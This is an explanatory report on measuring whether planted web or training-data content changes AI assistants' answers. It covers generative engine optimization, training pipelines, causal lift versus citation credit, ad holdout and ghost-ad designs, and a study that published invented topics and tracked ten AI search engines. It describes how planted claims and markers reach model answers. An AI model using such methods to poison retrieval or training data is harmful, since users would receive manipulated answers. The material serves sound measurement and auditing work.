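# Measuring whether planted content changes what AI systems tell users

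## How outside text reaches an AI answer, and what counts as causing a change

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions using text that other people wrote. Some of that text was used to train the assistant's language model, and some is fetched from the web after the user asks a question. Outsiders can try to influence answers through either route. A company can publish pages that praise its own product, a government can run news sites that carry its version of a war, and a prankster can publish a made-up claim and wait for an assistant to repeat it. Planted content is text that someone places on the web or in training data to change AI answers, or to test whether it does.

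The commercial practice is called "generative engine optimization," a term that *GEO* (Aggarwal et al., 2023) introduced for methods that help website owners gain visibility in answers that a model writes from web sources. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes the aim as increasing a text's presence in such answers, its chance of being cited, or its influence on them. Google, in its guide for website owners, dismisses many of the popular techniques as ineffective on its own search. Finding out whether a given text worked requires comparing what the system told users with what it would have told them without the text. That second answer, called the counterfactual, can't be observed directly.

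### Through training

Most developers disclose little about how they assemble training data. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole path from web page to finished model.

The team started from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The snapshots held 252.6 billion documents and ended on 31 December 2024, so a page posted in January 2025 could not be in this part of the data. Filters then removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, common spam phrases, and text in languages other than English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication removed exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recurred across pages, leaving 9.7 billion. This would have removed nearly all copies of an article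 posted on a thousand sites.

A classifier scored each remaining document for quality, and the team repeated the best-scoring text up to seven times and left out the worst. The classifier's examples of good text came partly from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, so a clear explanatory page was presumably more likely to be kept and repeated than a slogan.

Pretraining on this mixture, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually on less data that is more specialised. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, so a document included in it made up about sixty times as large a share of the data as it would in pretraining. A little over a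 quarter of the mid-training mixture was filtered web pages. Other parts had been rewritten by a language model, which, for instance, turned Reddit threads from academic forums into multiple-choice questions and Wikipedia passages into reading exercises. Such rewriting can preserve a planted claim but remove its marker, a distinctive phrase, name or number included so that the text can be traced.

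Post-training follows a further stage of training on long documents. During post-training, the model learns from example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for correct ones. Post-training makes little direct use of crawled pages, but it changes how the model uses what it learned earlier. A planted claim that the model could complete after pretraining may therefore not appear in the finished assistant's answers.

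### Through retrieval

Retrieval is the quicker route because a page only needs to get into a search index, and no one has to train a new model. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect training data and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search, and a website owner can allow one and block the other. (If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.) An experimenter could therefore keep a test site out of training while leaving it open to search, though copies on other people's sites could still end up in training data.

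When a user asks a question, the system first decides whether to search. If it does, the model usually rewrites the question as several queries, a step that Google calls query fan-out. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might produce one query about herbicides and another about removing weeds without chemicals. The system then retrieves and ranks pages, and the model selects from them, writes its answer and attaches links.

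Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed these steps by sending 651 questions about US home internet to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's programming interface, which returns the queries and the list of pages along with the answer. The model wrote about four queries per search, consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. How often and how high the search returned a page explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while all the page features Chen and Koudas measured explained 2.8%. Wording still mattered, mostly because pages that matched the queries in meaning did better in the search. A planted page can easily fail in the search, before the model reads any of it.

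The links under an answer are a poor guide to what the model read. In the programming interface, Chen and Koudas found all 22,315 cited addresses among the pages the search had returned. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), who declare that they run a company selling such measurements, studied the consumer version of ChatGPT in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*. Only 5 of the 604 addresses credited in the answers appeared among the 1,481 search results its interface exposed, most likely because the exposed list covers only part of the searching. Google's models also identify more supporting pages while they generate a response, according to its *AI features and your website*, so a link may point to a page that the system found for a sentence it had already started writing.

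The two routes also interact. Chen and Koudas questioned the model behind ChatGPT with search switched off to find which brands it already associated with a question. When the model had that association, it wrote the brand into its searches in 67% of cases, compared with 11% otherwise. In 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands that the user had not named, no cited page named the brand. So text in the training data can influence a later search, and it can also put a product into an answer without a link to a source.

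### Two potential outcomes

The standard definition of a causal effect, as set out in Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), fits this problem well. Each unit u, which here could be one question put to one assistant at one moment, has two potential outcomes: Yₜ(u), the response if the unit gets the treatment, and Y꜀(u), the response if it does not. The effect on that unit is the difference, Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u). We can observe only one of the two outcomes, because the assistant either had access to the planted page at that moment or did not. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. His statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over many units instead, by comparing the average outcome of units that get the treatment with that of units that do not. If chance alone decides which units get the treatment, the two groups do not differ systematically in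 anything else.

A language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same question with the same set of pages can yield many answers. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) concludes that the counterfactual (here, what the model would have answered without the planted content) is itself a distribution, and that anyone without access to the model's internals has to run the model enough times to estimate it.

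For a change to a document, Martinez writes the average effect as follows (in slightly lighter notation):

τ(m) = E[ m{Y(T(d))} − m{Y(d)} ]

Here d is the original document, T(d) is the same document after the change, and Y is the system's answer when given either version. The function m measures some feature of the answer, for example scoring 1 if it names a product and 0 if it does not, and E is the average. The question, the engine, the other documents, their order and the timing are either held fixed or randomised. When the planted page is new, the natural baseline is the answer without that page.

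### Lift and credit

Suppose an assistant names a particular product in 40 of 100 answers when the planted page is available and in 35 of 100 when it is not, and assume for now that these are the true long-run rates. The lift is 5 percentage points. Dividing the lift by the rate without the page gives the relative lift, which is 5/35, or about 14%.

Now suppose that all 40 answers cite the page. A monitoring tool that assigns an answer to whatever source appears in it could credit the page with all 40, eight times the lift. This is credit attribution. It needs no comparison with the counterfactual, which is why it is so easy to do and why it cannot settle the matter: on average 35 of those answers would have named the product anyway. It can also err in the other direction, since a page that shaped the answer through training data gets no link and no credit. (The lift has a limitation too,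 in that it is a net figure. Five points is what one would see if the page brought the product into eight answers and pushed it out of three.)

Mehri and colleagues interpret citation counts as estimates of the probability that a system shows a source, and they make no claim about the effect of anything a publisher does.

Comparing websites that use a technique with websites that do not is hardly better. In Chen and Koudas's data, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than pages without one, because heavily cited websites use such blocks more. When they compared pages within the same website, the difference was −3.4% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

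### The whole path or the last step

The size of a lift depends on which steps between publication and answer it covers. The total effect of a planted page is the effect of publishing it, through every step from crawling to the written answer. The effect given retrieval is the page's effect once the system has fetched it. Suppose, in the example above, that the system fetches the page for a quarter of the answers and the page has no effect on the rest. A total effect of 5 points then means an effect of 20 points on the answers for which the page was fetched. Both figures are correct, but a seller of optimization services will prefer to quote the larger one.

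The best-known number in the field is conditional in this way. Aggarwal and colleagues reported visibility gains of up to 40%, but as Martinez explains, they gave the model five search results and rewrote one of them, so the rewritten page was always among the results the model received. The gain was in the page's share of the answer's text, weighted by position, which rose from 19.3% to 27.2%.

The two effects can even have opposite signs. Martinez cites a test on SAGEO Arena, a benchmark with 171,003 documents that includes the search and ranking steps. Rewriting the body text of pages to suit the answer engine lowered their presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and their final citations by about 6%. A rewrite that helps a page once the model has retrieved it may also keep the page out of the search results. The same division applies to training. An experiment that inserts text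 directly into a training mixture skips the crawl and the filters, so it measures only the text's effect if it gets past them.

### Cited, repeated, believed

A study also has to specify which outcome m stands for. Three outcomes matter here, and in practice one can occur without the others. Suppose a planted page asserts that a herbal supplement cures insomnia and describes an invented trial. An assistant might link to the page beside a remark about dosage and use nothing else from it. It might repeat the trial's results, perhaps with a warning that no journal published them. Or it might tell the user that the supplement works, when it would have called the evidence thin without the page.

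Being cited is the easiest of these to count and the least informative. In an early audit of four AI search engines that Martinez summarises, only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) separates how often an engine selects a page from how much the page appears to influence the answer's text and structure. That influence may not be real, since an answer can resemble a page because both repeat what a dozen other pages contain. Martinez argues that a true measure of absorption would compare answers with and without the source and look at which facts and phrasings change.

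The conclusion matters most to the user. It is harder to measure because someone has to decide beforehand what would count as a changed conclusion and then classify every answer. The three lifts can also move in different directions. For example, an assistant that identifies a page as disguised advertising might cite it more but recommend the product less.

### Why one before-and-after comparison fails

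Asking the assistant a question before publishing the page and again a few weeks later can mislead, because the answer may have been changing anyway. Holland gives the example of someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on. The switch seems to be the cause, unless the light had already been going on and off by itself.

AI answers vary on their own because the model samples them at random. If the planted page had no effect and the assistant named the product in a little under 40% of answers throughout, two batches of 100 answers would still differ by five or more mentions about half the time, and five mentions is the entire lift in the example.

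Asking more often solves this problem but not the others. Companies update their models and search indexes without notice. Chen and Koudas measured how ChatGPT's citation counts varied between pages of a website. About two thirds of that variation was repeatable within a single fortnight, but fortnights ten weeks apart had only 14% of it in common. From outside, a change in how the engine splits a question into queries can look exactly like a change in the page's standing. Rivals also put up their own pages, and newspapers review the product, quite possibly because of the same launch that prompted the planted page.

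A large sample can make matters worse by creating false confidence. Mehri and colleagues simulated a study in which all the queries shared the same few collection days, and computed 95% intervals that ignored day-to-day shocks. The intervals contained the true value in 76% of runs with 25 queries, but in only 16% with 1,600 queries. Measuring a randomly chosen untreated group over the same period helps. Advertisers call this group a holdout.

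### When the control group feels the treatment

Even a concurrent control group can mislead if treating one unit affects the outcomes of others. Statisticians call this interference, and the simple definition of an effect assumes it doesn't happen. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of breastfeeding and infant weight. One baby's weight does not normally depend on how another is fed, but in crowded conditions it might, if infections spread from children with weaker immunity.

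Interference is common in advertising on search pages. Nabi, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Interference in Sponsored Search Advertising*, studied Bing and found that whether users click on an ad depends on the other ads on the page and their positions. A poor ad at the top can put users off the rest. Each ad therefore has a separate outcome for each arrangement of the whole page, rather than a single outcome "with treatment".

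Space in an AI answer is limited. If it recommends three products, a fourth can enter only by displacing one. Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding references to pages raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked source by 115.1% and lowered that of the first-ranked source by 30.3%. Part of this trade-off comes from the measure itself, because the sources' shares must add up to 100%, but a reader's attention is similarly limited.

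Interference distorts measured lift when planting a page for one product also changes how often its rivals appear. Suppose two rival products each appear in 35 of 100 answers, and an experimenter plants a page for one and uses the other as the control. The treated product rises to 40 by taking five places from its rival, which falls to 30. The comparison shows a 10-point gain, double the real one. Control questions from a market where the treated product does not compete would avoid this. But the gain may shrink to nothing once every rival plants pages too, and those controls would not detect that. To measure it, Martinez recommends repeating the experiment with none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the competing documents treated.

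## Advertising lift studies and how their design carries over

Online advertisers can count the people who saw an ad and then bought something, but they cannot observe what those people would have bought without the ad. Anyone testing planted content has the same problem. Researchers working with Yahoo, Google, eBay and Facebook have run hundreds of randomised trials to measure the effect of ads. The trials show how misleading such counts can be, and a study of AI answers can borrow much of their design.

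### Why people who see an ad buy more anyway

Comparing people who saw an ad with people who did not can overstate the ad's effect. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, quote the president of comScore, a large measurement company, who in 2008 called this method "straightforward" and used it to report a 300% improvement. Lewis and Rao reply that if ads worked that well, they should cost at least ten times as much as they do.

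The two groups differ before the ad appears. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, describe how this happens on Facebook. Users have to visit Facebook during the campaign to see the ad, and frequent visitors tend to be more active elsewhere on the web, including in online shops. An auction then decides which ad fills each space on the page, and a bid counts for more if the platform predicts that the user will do what the advertiser wants. The ad therefore goes mostly to likely buyers, some of whom would have bought without seeing it. Selection bias is the part of the difference between the groups that comes from who saw the ad rather than from the ad itself.

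Because ads are cheap, selection bias can be far larger than any plausible effect. In Lewis and Rao's example, showing an ad costs half a cent and a sale earns $30, so the ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If viewers were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than other people, the selection bias would be 600 times the ad's effect. Lewis and Rao call that a very modest degree of targeting. Ten points seems more than modest, but even a gap of a tenth of a point would be six times the effect.

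AI search has the same problem. A system fetches a page for questions that the page matches, and the assistant would often have named the product in answer to those questions anyway. Chen and Koudas found that the model tends to search for brands it already knows, which is probably part of the reason. Comparing answers that cite a page with answers that don't therefore repeats the advertisers' mistake.

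### From holdouts to ghost ads

A randomised holdout removes the bias. Before the campaign starts, the platform randomly picks, say, 10% of the target audience and never shows them the ad. Advertisers dislike holdouts because withholding a profitable ad loses sales, as *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) explains.

Another problem is that many people in the treatment group never see the ad, perhaps because they did not go online that week or because another advertiser won the auction. Comparing only those who saw it with the whole holdout would reintroduce selection bias.

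**Intent-to-treat analysis** avoids this by comparing everyone assigned to the treatment group with everyone assigned to the holdout, whether or not they saw anything. The result is unbiased but diluted. Suppose 10% of the treatment group see the ad, and it raises their purchase rate by one percentage point. The whole group's rate then rises by only 0.1 points. Dividing by the exposed share recovers the full point, provided that the ad has no effect on people who did not see it:

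effect on those who saw the ad = (rate in treatment group − rate in holdout) ÷ share of treatment group who saw it

The division also multiplies the random error by ten. If purchases vary equally among exposed and unexposed people, the experiment needs 1/p times as many users, where p is the exposed share, for the same precision as an analysis of only those who saw the ad or would have seen it. That is ten times as many at 10% and 33 times at 3%. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer say in *Ghost Ads* (2016) that the exposed share can be 3% or less when the eligible audience is everyone online.

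**Placebo ads** identify the people in the holdout who would have seen the ad. The platform shows the holdout a neutral ad, usually for a charity, under the same settings, and the analyst compares people who saw the real ad with people who saw the placebo. Placebo ads cost money, but the more serious problem is that modern platforms learn who responds to each ad. Johnson and colleagues imagine a campaign for Christian Louboutin shoes with a sea turtle charity as the placebo. The platform soon shows the shoe ad to people who visit fashion sites and the charity ad to people who visit nature sites. The two audiences no longer match, and the fashion audience would have bought more shoes even without the ad.

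The placebo also gives the wrong counterfactual. If Louboutin stopped advertising, other advertisers, including rival shoemakers, would take its ad space. A charity ad in that space keeps those rivals out, so the comparison leaves out any business the real ad protected from them.

**Ghost ads** solve both problems. Users in the holdout see whatever ad would have run without the campaign, and the platform records a ghost ad each time the experimental ad would have appeared. The analyst then compares users who saw the experimental ad with holdout users who have a ghost ad on record.

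Google's display network could not do this exactly, because the websites that carry its ads sometimes reject one at the last moment. Johnson and colleagues therefore developed a variant called predicted ghost ads. For users in both groups, the platform first runs a simulated auction that includes the experimental ad and logs each time the ad wins. It then runs the real auction, leaving the ad out for users in the holdout. The analyst compares all users with a logged win across the two groups, then divides the difference by the share of those in the treatment group who saw the ad. Selecting users by the log in one group and by actual exposure in the other would bring back selection bias.

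They tried it on a sporting goods retailer's two-week campaign, which showed ads to people who had recently browsed its website, many of whom might well have come back anyway. Among 566,377 users with a logged win, 70% of them in the treatment group, the ads raised site visits by 17.2% and sales by 10.8%. The campaign cost $30,500, and placebo ads would have raised that by 43%. An intent-to-treat analysis of the same trial gave estimates with 6 to 16 times the variance. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) reports on a later collection of 432 trials on the same network, with median lifts of 17% for site visits and 8% for conversions, the actions advertisers want users to take.

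Facebook combines these methods. For holdout users, it keeps the experimental ad in the auction until the last step and, if the ad wins, shows the runner-up instead. Its intent-to-treat analysis covers only users for whom the ad entered at least one auction. In the median trial that Gordon and colleagues studied, 77% of the treatment group saw the ad, so users who didn't see it diluted the measured effect only a little.

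In a **regional holdout**, the advertiser switches the ads off in some regions, leaves them on in others, and compares total sales. This is an intent-to-treat analysis with regions as the units, and it works even when nobody can track individual users from ad to purchase. It loses precision because a country has a limited number of regions and most people in each of them never see the ad.

### What the trials found

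eBay used both on-off tests and regional holdouts to check its spending on search ads, which Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe. Some of those ads appeared when people searched for eBay by name. When the company stopped buying them on Microsoft's search engine, 99.5% of the lost clicks arrived through the ordinary unpaid link instead. For keywords that did not include the brand, eBay switched off its Google ads in about 30% of US media markets for 60 days. The estimated return on the ads was −63%, meaning that the company lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent. A conventional regression with controls for region and date had put the return above 1,600%. New and infrequent customers did respond to the ads, but most of the money went on frequent customers who would have come anyway.

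When a user asks about a company by name and the assistant cites the company's own page, the company is probably in much the same position as eBay with its brand ads. The assistant would have had plenty to say about the company without that page, so the citation may be less of a success than it looks.

Facebook was a good place to test whether enough data about users makes it possible to correct for selection, because it has a great deal of such data and runs randomised trials for its advertisers. In 2019 Gordon, Zettelmeyer and two co-authors compared estimates from the standard statistical corrections with the results of 15 large trials and found that they could differ substantially. The later study by Gordon and colleagues used 663 trials from late 2019 and early 2020, with a median of about 7.3 million users per trial. They set aside the holdout group and tried to estimate each trial's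 result from the treatment group alone, by comparing users who saw the ad with users who happened not to.

The researchers had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's prediction of whether the user would respond, and they tried two methods. Matching compares exposed and unexposed users who had similar predicted chances of seeing the ad. Double machine learning predicts both who will see the ad and who will buy, then estimates the ad's effect from the variation those predictions leave unexplained. The median lifts, relative to the rate without the ad, were as follows.

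| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually improved on the raw comparison, but neither came close to the trial results. Where a trial found a statistically significant lift, the machine-learning estimate differed significantly from it 75% of the time. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. To correct for the selection, an analyst would need to know, for every auction, whether the ad took part, whether it won and whether it appeared on the screen. Platforms seldom keep such records because they run billions of auctions a day.

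This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct citation counts by controlling for factors such as page length and domain authority. An outside analyst of AI search knows much less about why a system picked a page than Facebook knows about why it showed a user an ad. But the corrections worked better when few people would have converted without the ad, because there was then less selection to correct. Planting a claim about something that did not previously exist is an extreme case of this, since AI systems should almost never make the claim without the planted text.

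Randomisation removes the bias but leaves the noise. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 trials with large US retailers and financial firms, on which the advertisers had spent $2.8 million. They illustrate the difficulty with a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return at a 50% profit margin, it has to raise sales by 35 cents per person. The average person spends $7 at the retailer over the period, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. With N people in each group, the expected t-statistic (the effect divided by its standard error) is

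t = √(N/2) × (0.35/75)

With a million people in each group, t is 3.3 and the trial will probably detect that the ads had an effect, but with 100,000 in each, t is about 1.04 and the trial will miss a profitable effect 74% of the time.

Measuring whether the ads were worth the money is harder still. The median standard error on the return was 26.1 percentage points, so an estimated return of 20% would have a 95% interval from about −31% to 71%. Only three of the 25 trials could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), concludes that an informative trial can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks.

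Observational estimates are still not a better choice. In the typical campaign, seeing the ad explains about five millionths of the variation in sales. If the analyst failed to control for a difference between users that explained a hundredth of one percent of that variation, the difference would be much bigger than the ad's effect.

AI answers should be easier to measure than sales. An answer either names the product or does not, so no single answer can distort the average the way one very large purchase can. If the share of answers naming the product rises from 35% to 40%, the effect is about a tenth of a standard deviation. That ratio of effect to standard deviation is about twenty times the one in Lewis and Rao's example, and the number of observations needed falls with the square of the ratio. (A later section covers sample sizes.) But a company that wants to know whether AI answers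 increased its sales faces the same noise in sales that Lewis and Rao did, plus the noise in the answers.

### Using a few experiments to correct everyday counts

Companies can't run a trial for every campaign, and they need figures every day. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, describe how TikTok, where they work, combines the two. Its attribution system credits new users to ads all the time, and occasional trials measure how many of them the ads really brought in. If A is the number of new users credited to ads, the share that would have come anyway is

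C = 1 − lift/A

where lift here is a number of users rather than a rate. A model learns from past trials how the lift varies with the season, the amount of advertising and the growth of unpaid sign-ups, and it then predicts the lift for days without a trial.

Li and colleagues tested the model on 18 rounds of trials, using earlier trials to predict later ones. In the eight comparisons for which they publish figures, the uncorrected counts were 179% to 334% too high, so roughly 64% to 77% of the credited users would have come anyway. The corrected estimates were within 10% of the trial results. Across all 18 rounds, the correction reduced the error by 91%. TikTok also splits the corrected totals among individual campaigns, but Li and colleagues warn that these finer figures are allocations rather than measured effects. Any flaw in the trials carries over to the corrected estimates, and a product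 launch or a change in the market can make the learned relationship out of date.

A related method predicts trial results from a campaign's characteristics, including its ordinary attribution figures. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (Konitzer, 2026) reports that a model trained on 2,226 trials at Meta explained 88% of the variation in measured effects across campaigns it had not been trained on. Counting sales within seven days of a click explained 19%. Attribution data can therefore be useful for prediction, as long as trials supply the measured effects used to train the model.

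Konitzer, who works for GrowthLoop, a company that runs customer holdouts, is mainly concerned with the opposite error, in which attribution misses purchases that ads caused. For example, someone sees a product in a video app but buys it from a marketplace they trust more, and the app gets no credit. In a simulation where ads caused 15 extra purchases per 1,000 people, attribution counted 5.5, while an intent-to-treat comparison of all purchases gave an estimate of 15.4. Text that reaches an assistant through training also gets no credit, because the assistant doesn't link to it.

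Citation counts could be calibrated in the same way as TikTok's sign-ups. Someone would first have to run enough randomised tests, on enough kinds of question, to learn how many citations of a page correspond to one changed answer. That number would probably need frequent updating, because the citation patterns Chen and Koudas tracked shifted quickly.

### What corresponds to what

The advertising researchers do not discuss AI answers. In the table, "own analogy" marks a correspondence not taken from any source. Martinez, the survey of optimization studies, is the source for the AI side of two rows, but not for the comparison with advertising.

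| In advertising | When the system searches the web | When the text is in training data | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | One question in a fresh session | One topic or document | Own analogy |
| Impression | The system passes the page to the model | The training run includes the document | Own analogy |
| Holdout | Answers produced without the page | Topics whose documents chance left out | Martinez for search; own analogy for training |
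| Placebo ad | A neutral page in the same position | A neutral document of the same length | Own analogy |
| Ghost ad | A page the system would have used but randomly withheld, with a log entry | A document that passed every filter but was randomly withheld, with a log entry | Own analogy |
| Regional holdout | Subjects on which the publisher, by lot, posts nothing | The same | Own analogy |
| Sale | The answer cites the page, repeats its claim or changes its conclusion | The answer repeats the claim or changes its conclusion | Martinez, whose formula allows any measured feature of the answer |

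The ghost ad is the most useful design in the table. When a user asks a question, a search company's system could check whether the planted page is among those it is about to give the model. If so, the system would log this and, with equal probability, either leave the page in or remove it and move the next-ranked page up, just as Facebook shows the runner-up's ad. The analyst would then compare the logged answers in the two groups. The difference is the page's effect when it is retrieved, undiluted by questions for which it never came up.

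Moving the next page up matters because leaving a gap, or filling it with neutral text, would compare the planted page with a world in which its competitors had disappeared too. The charity ads have the same flaw. A neutral page published on the open web would also have the charity ads' other flaw, because search engines match pages to questions, and a page about sea turtles would come up for different questions than a page about shoes.

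Assistants that search several times pose a problem that Johnson and colleagues met on platforms that adapt to each user. Someone who clicks on a shoe ad then gets more shoe ads, so the treatment and holdout groups have different histories after the first ad. The first ad is still comparable between the groups, and Johnson and colleagues count everything from that point on. Similarly, a model that reads a planted page may next search for a product the page mentions. An analyst should therefore compare all answers from the point where the model would first have used the page, and should not match them on which pages the model read afterwards.

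Outsiders can't control that coin toss, but they can randomise which pages are published. A researcher could write pages on 200 subjects, publish a random half of them, and ask an assistant about all 200. Comparing all the answers on published subjects with those on unpublished ones is an intent-to-treat analysis, and it estimates the total effect of publishing. Dividing that estimate by the share of answers on published subjects for which the system fetched the page gives the effect when the page is retrieved, which is how five points became 20 in the earlier example.

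That division assumes that a page affects answers only when the system fetches it. The assumption fails if other websites repeat the page's claim and the system fetches those instead, or if the page gets into the training data of the next model. Five points would still be a valid estimate of the total effect, but 20 would be too high.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Ad trials depend on showing an ad to some people and withholding it from others. This design can carry over to content that an AI system finds through search, because the system assembles a new set of pages for each question. It doesn't carry over to content that influences a model through training, because everyone who uses that model gets the influenced version, leaving no untreated users to serve as a holdout. Comparing this year's model with last year's does not help much, since the developer will have changed a great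 deal besides one document.

A developer could train a second model without the document and put the same questions to both models, so it would not need to give each version to a random half of its users. It would need several training runs of each kind, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. It is cheaper to randomise the documents instead of the users, inserting some and withholding others within one training run, as a later section describes.

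The second difference is who controls the experiment. An advertiser on Facebook can get a randomised holdout at no extra charge, because the platform decides who sees what and records the result. An outside auditor of an AI assistant can decide what to publish, but cannot control whether the crawler collects it, the filters keep it or the search returns it. If the system reveals its sources, the auditor can see which pages it used, but not when it would have used a withheld page. Sorting the answers afterwards by whether they used the page is no substitute for a randomised holdout. Konitzer makes the same point about ads, arguing that assignment has to come before exposure because exposure reflects the platform's own choices.

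Konitzer adds that to randomise people, an experimenter needs a list of everyone who might be affected. Facebook has one because its users log in. AI audits meet this condition only in part, because an auditor has no list of the questions people will ask an assistant and has to write or collect some. Random assignment then gives an unbiased estimate of the effect for those questions, but it cannot make them typical of what users ask. If most of them suit the planted page, the audit would show a large lift even if users hardly ever asked them.

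## Publishing invented topics and watching AI search engines pick them up

An outside auditor can't make an AI search engine withhold a page from a random half of its answers, but can get something close to a control group by writing about something that does not exist. If an assistant describes the laboratory results of a made-up protocol, those results must have come, directly or through a copy, from the person who made them up.

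In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published marked articles on the live web in April 2026 and questioned ten AI search engines about them every day. The ten were ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services. The study measures the total effect of publishing the articles, unlike experiments that begin after retrieval.

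Liu and colleagues first put 120 ordinary questions to each engine and recorded 17,211 citations to see which websites each engine cites most. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of Wenxin's. The researchers then posted the test articles on highly cited sites that let ordinary users publish, so the rates below describe well-placed articles rather than web pages in general.

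### Checking that nobody has heard of it

Before publishing, the researchers asked all ten engines about each invented topic. Two of them read the answers and marked an answer as substantive if it contained at least one factual claim specific to the topic. If they could not agree, they counted it as substantive. They call the resulting score prior knowledge density:

PKD = number of engines that gave a substantive answer ÷ 10

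A topic had to score below 0.05. With ten engines the score moves in steps of 0.1, so a topic passed only if it scored 0, meaning that no engine returned any information about it. This also excludes names for which an engine makes up a definition, because that definition could later be mistaken for an effect of the article.

The check can't work this way for a subject that people already discuss, such as whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. For that question, Liu and colleagues checked for markers instead of the topic. The markers in their article included an invented report by "Nexus Workforce Analytics" and a figure of 91.3%, and they required that the engines' earlier answers contain none of them.

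How well this works depends on the markers. "SOFDI-WP-2026-0371", the number of an invented white paper, is very unlikely to appear by chance. But the list for the programmer question also includes "junior developers", which almost any answer on the subject might contain. The researchers counted a marker only if they could attribute it to their article. They found markers in only a handful of those answers, so they must have disregarded that phrase when it appeared on its own. In a later part of the study, the figures listed for a theme park and a photography project both include 2,874 participants and 41,680 images, so an answer containing only those numbers could have drawn on either article.

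### Two rates

Liu and colleagues report two measures:

cite rate = answers that link to at least one of the study's articles ÷ all answers

marker appearance rate = answers whose text contains at least one marker ÷ all answers

The cite rate measures how often the engine displayed the article as a source, and the marker appearance rate measures how often a distinctive detail from the article appeared in the answer's text, with or without a link. A script searched for exact phrases and numbers, and two researchers reviewed possible paraphrases, counting unresolved cases as no marker. An answer that conveys an article's general point without any of its names or figures therefore also counts as no marker. Neither rate measures whether the engine's conclusion changed.

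### The main run

The main run used three topics. The invented concept was the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which supposedly reduced cavitation in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. The opinion topic was the programmer question, and the invented product was a split keyboard said to reduce wrist pressure by 62.3%. The researchers published one article per topic on each of nine sites, 27 in all, and asked every engine five questions per topic each day for a week.

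Of the 1,004 answers they collected, 176 linked to one of the articles, a cite rate of 17.5%, and 75 contained a marker, a rate of 7.5%. Without the articles both rates would have been practically zero, so the lifts are about 17.5 and 7.5 percentage points. (Relative lift is useless here, since it would mean dividing by zero.)

The rate varies widely between topics. Liu and colleagues report the rates by topic only from the day an engine first cited one of the articles, to separate what an engine does with an article from how long it takes to find it. The last column of the table gives rates for the whole week, recalculated from their counts. These rates are ranges because 46 of the 1,050 planned answers are missing and could belong to any topic.

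| Topic | Engines that ever cited an article | Cite rate after first citation | Marker rate after first citation | Cite rate over the whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 37–42% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | about 5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 9–10% |

The 62.9% citation rate excludes the two engines that never cited the protocol and all answers the others gave before they first cited it. Counting starts on a day that by definition includes at least one citation, so the sample is selected using the outcome the rate is supposed to measure. The rate is therefore not the chance that an AI search engine will cite a planted article.

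Yuanbao, Tencent's assistant, is the clearest case. Its cite rate for the protocol is 100%, but that is based on one day's five answers. Over the full week, it cited the protocol in five of about 35 answers, or 14%. Perplexity's rate is 37.1% by either method, because it cited the protocol from the first day. Yuanbao is therefore far ahead of Perplexity on the selected figures but far behind on the full-week figures. Liu and colleagues warn that the two kinds of rate are not directly comparable, and anyone estimating a lift should use the full-week rate.

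The two measures also diverge within single engines. Yuanbao and Perplexity cited articles about the protocol but never repeated a marker in the answers counted, while Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, cited one in 85.7% of its answers and repeated a marker in 65.7%. (The zeros also suggest that the researchers did not count an answer for merely repeating the protocol's name from the question.)

Judging by the table, existing discussion of a subject may protect it against planted text, but each row is a single topic. Liu and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause because the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together. The keyboard did much worse than the protocol, though both were fictitious. Its questions started from a user's needs and moved on to comparisons and a decision to buy, so real keyboards probably competed for space in the answers.

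### Ten more topics

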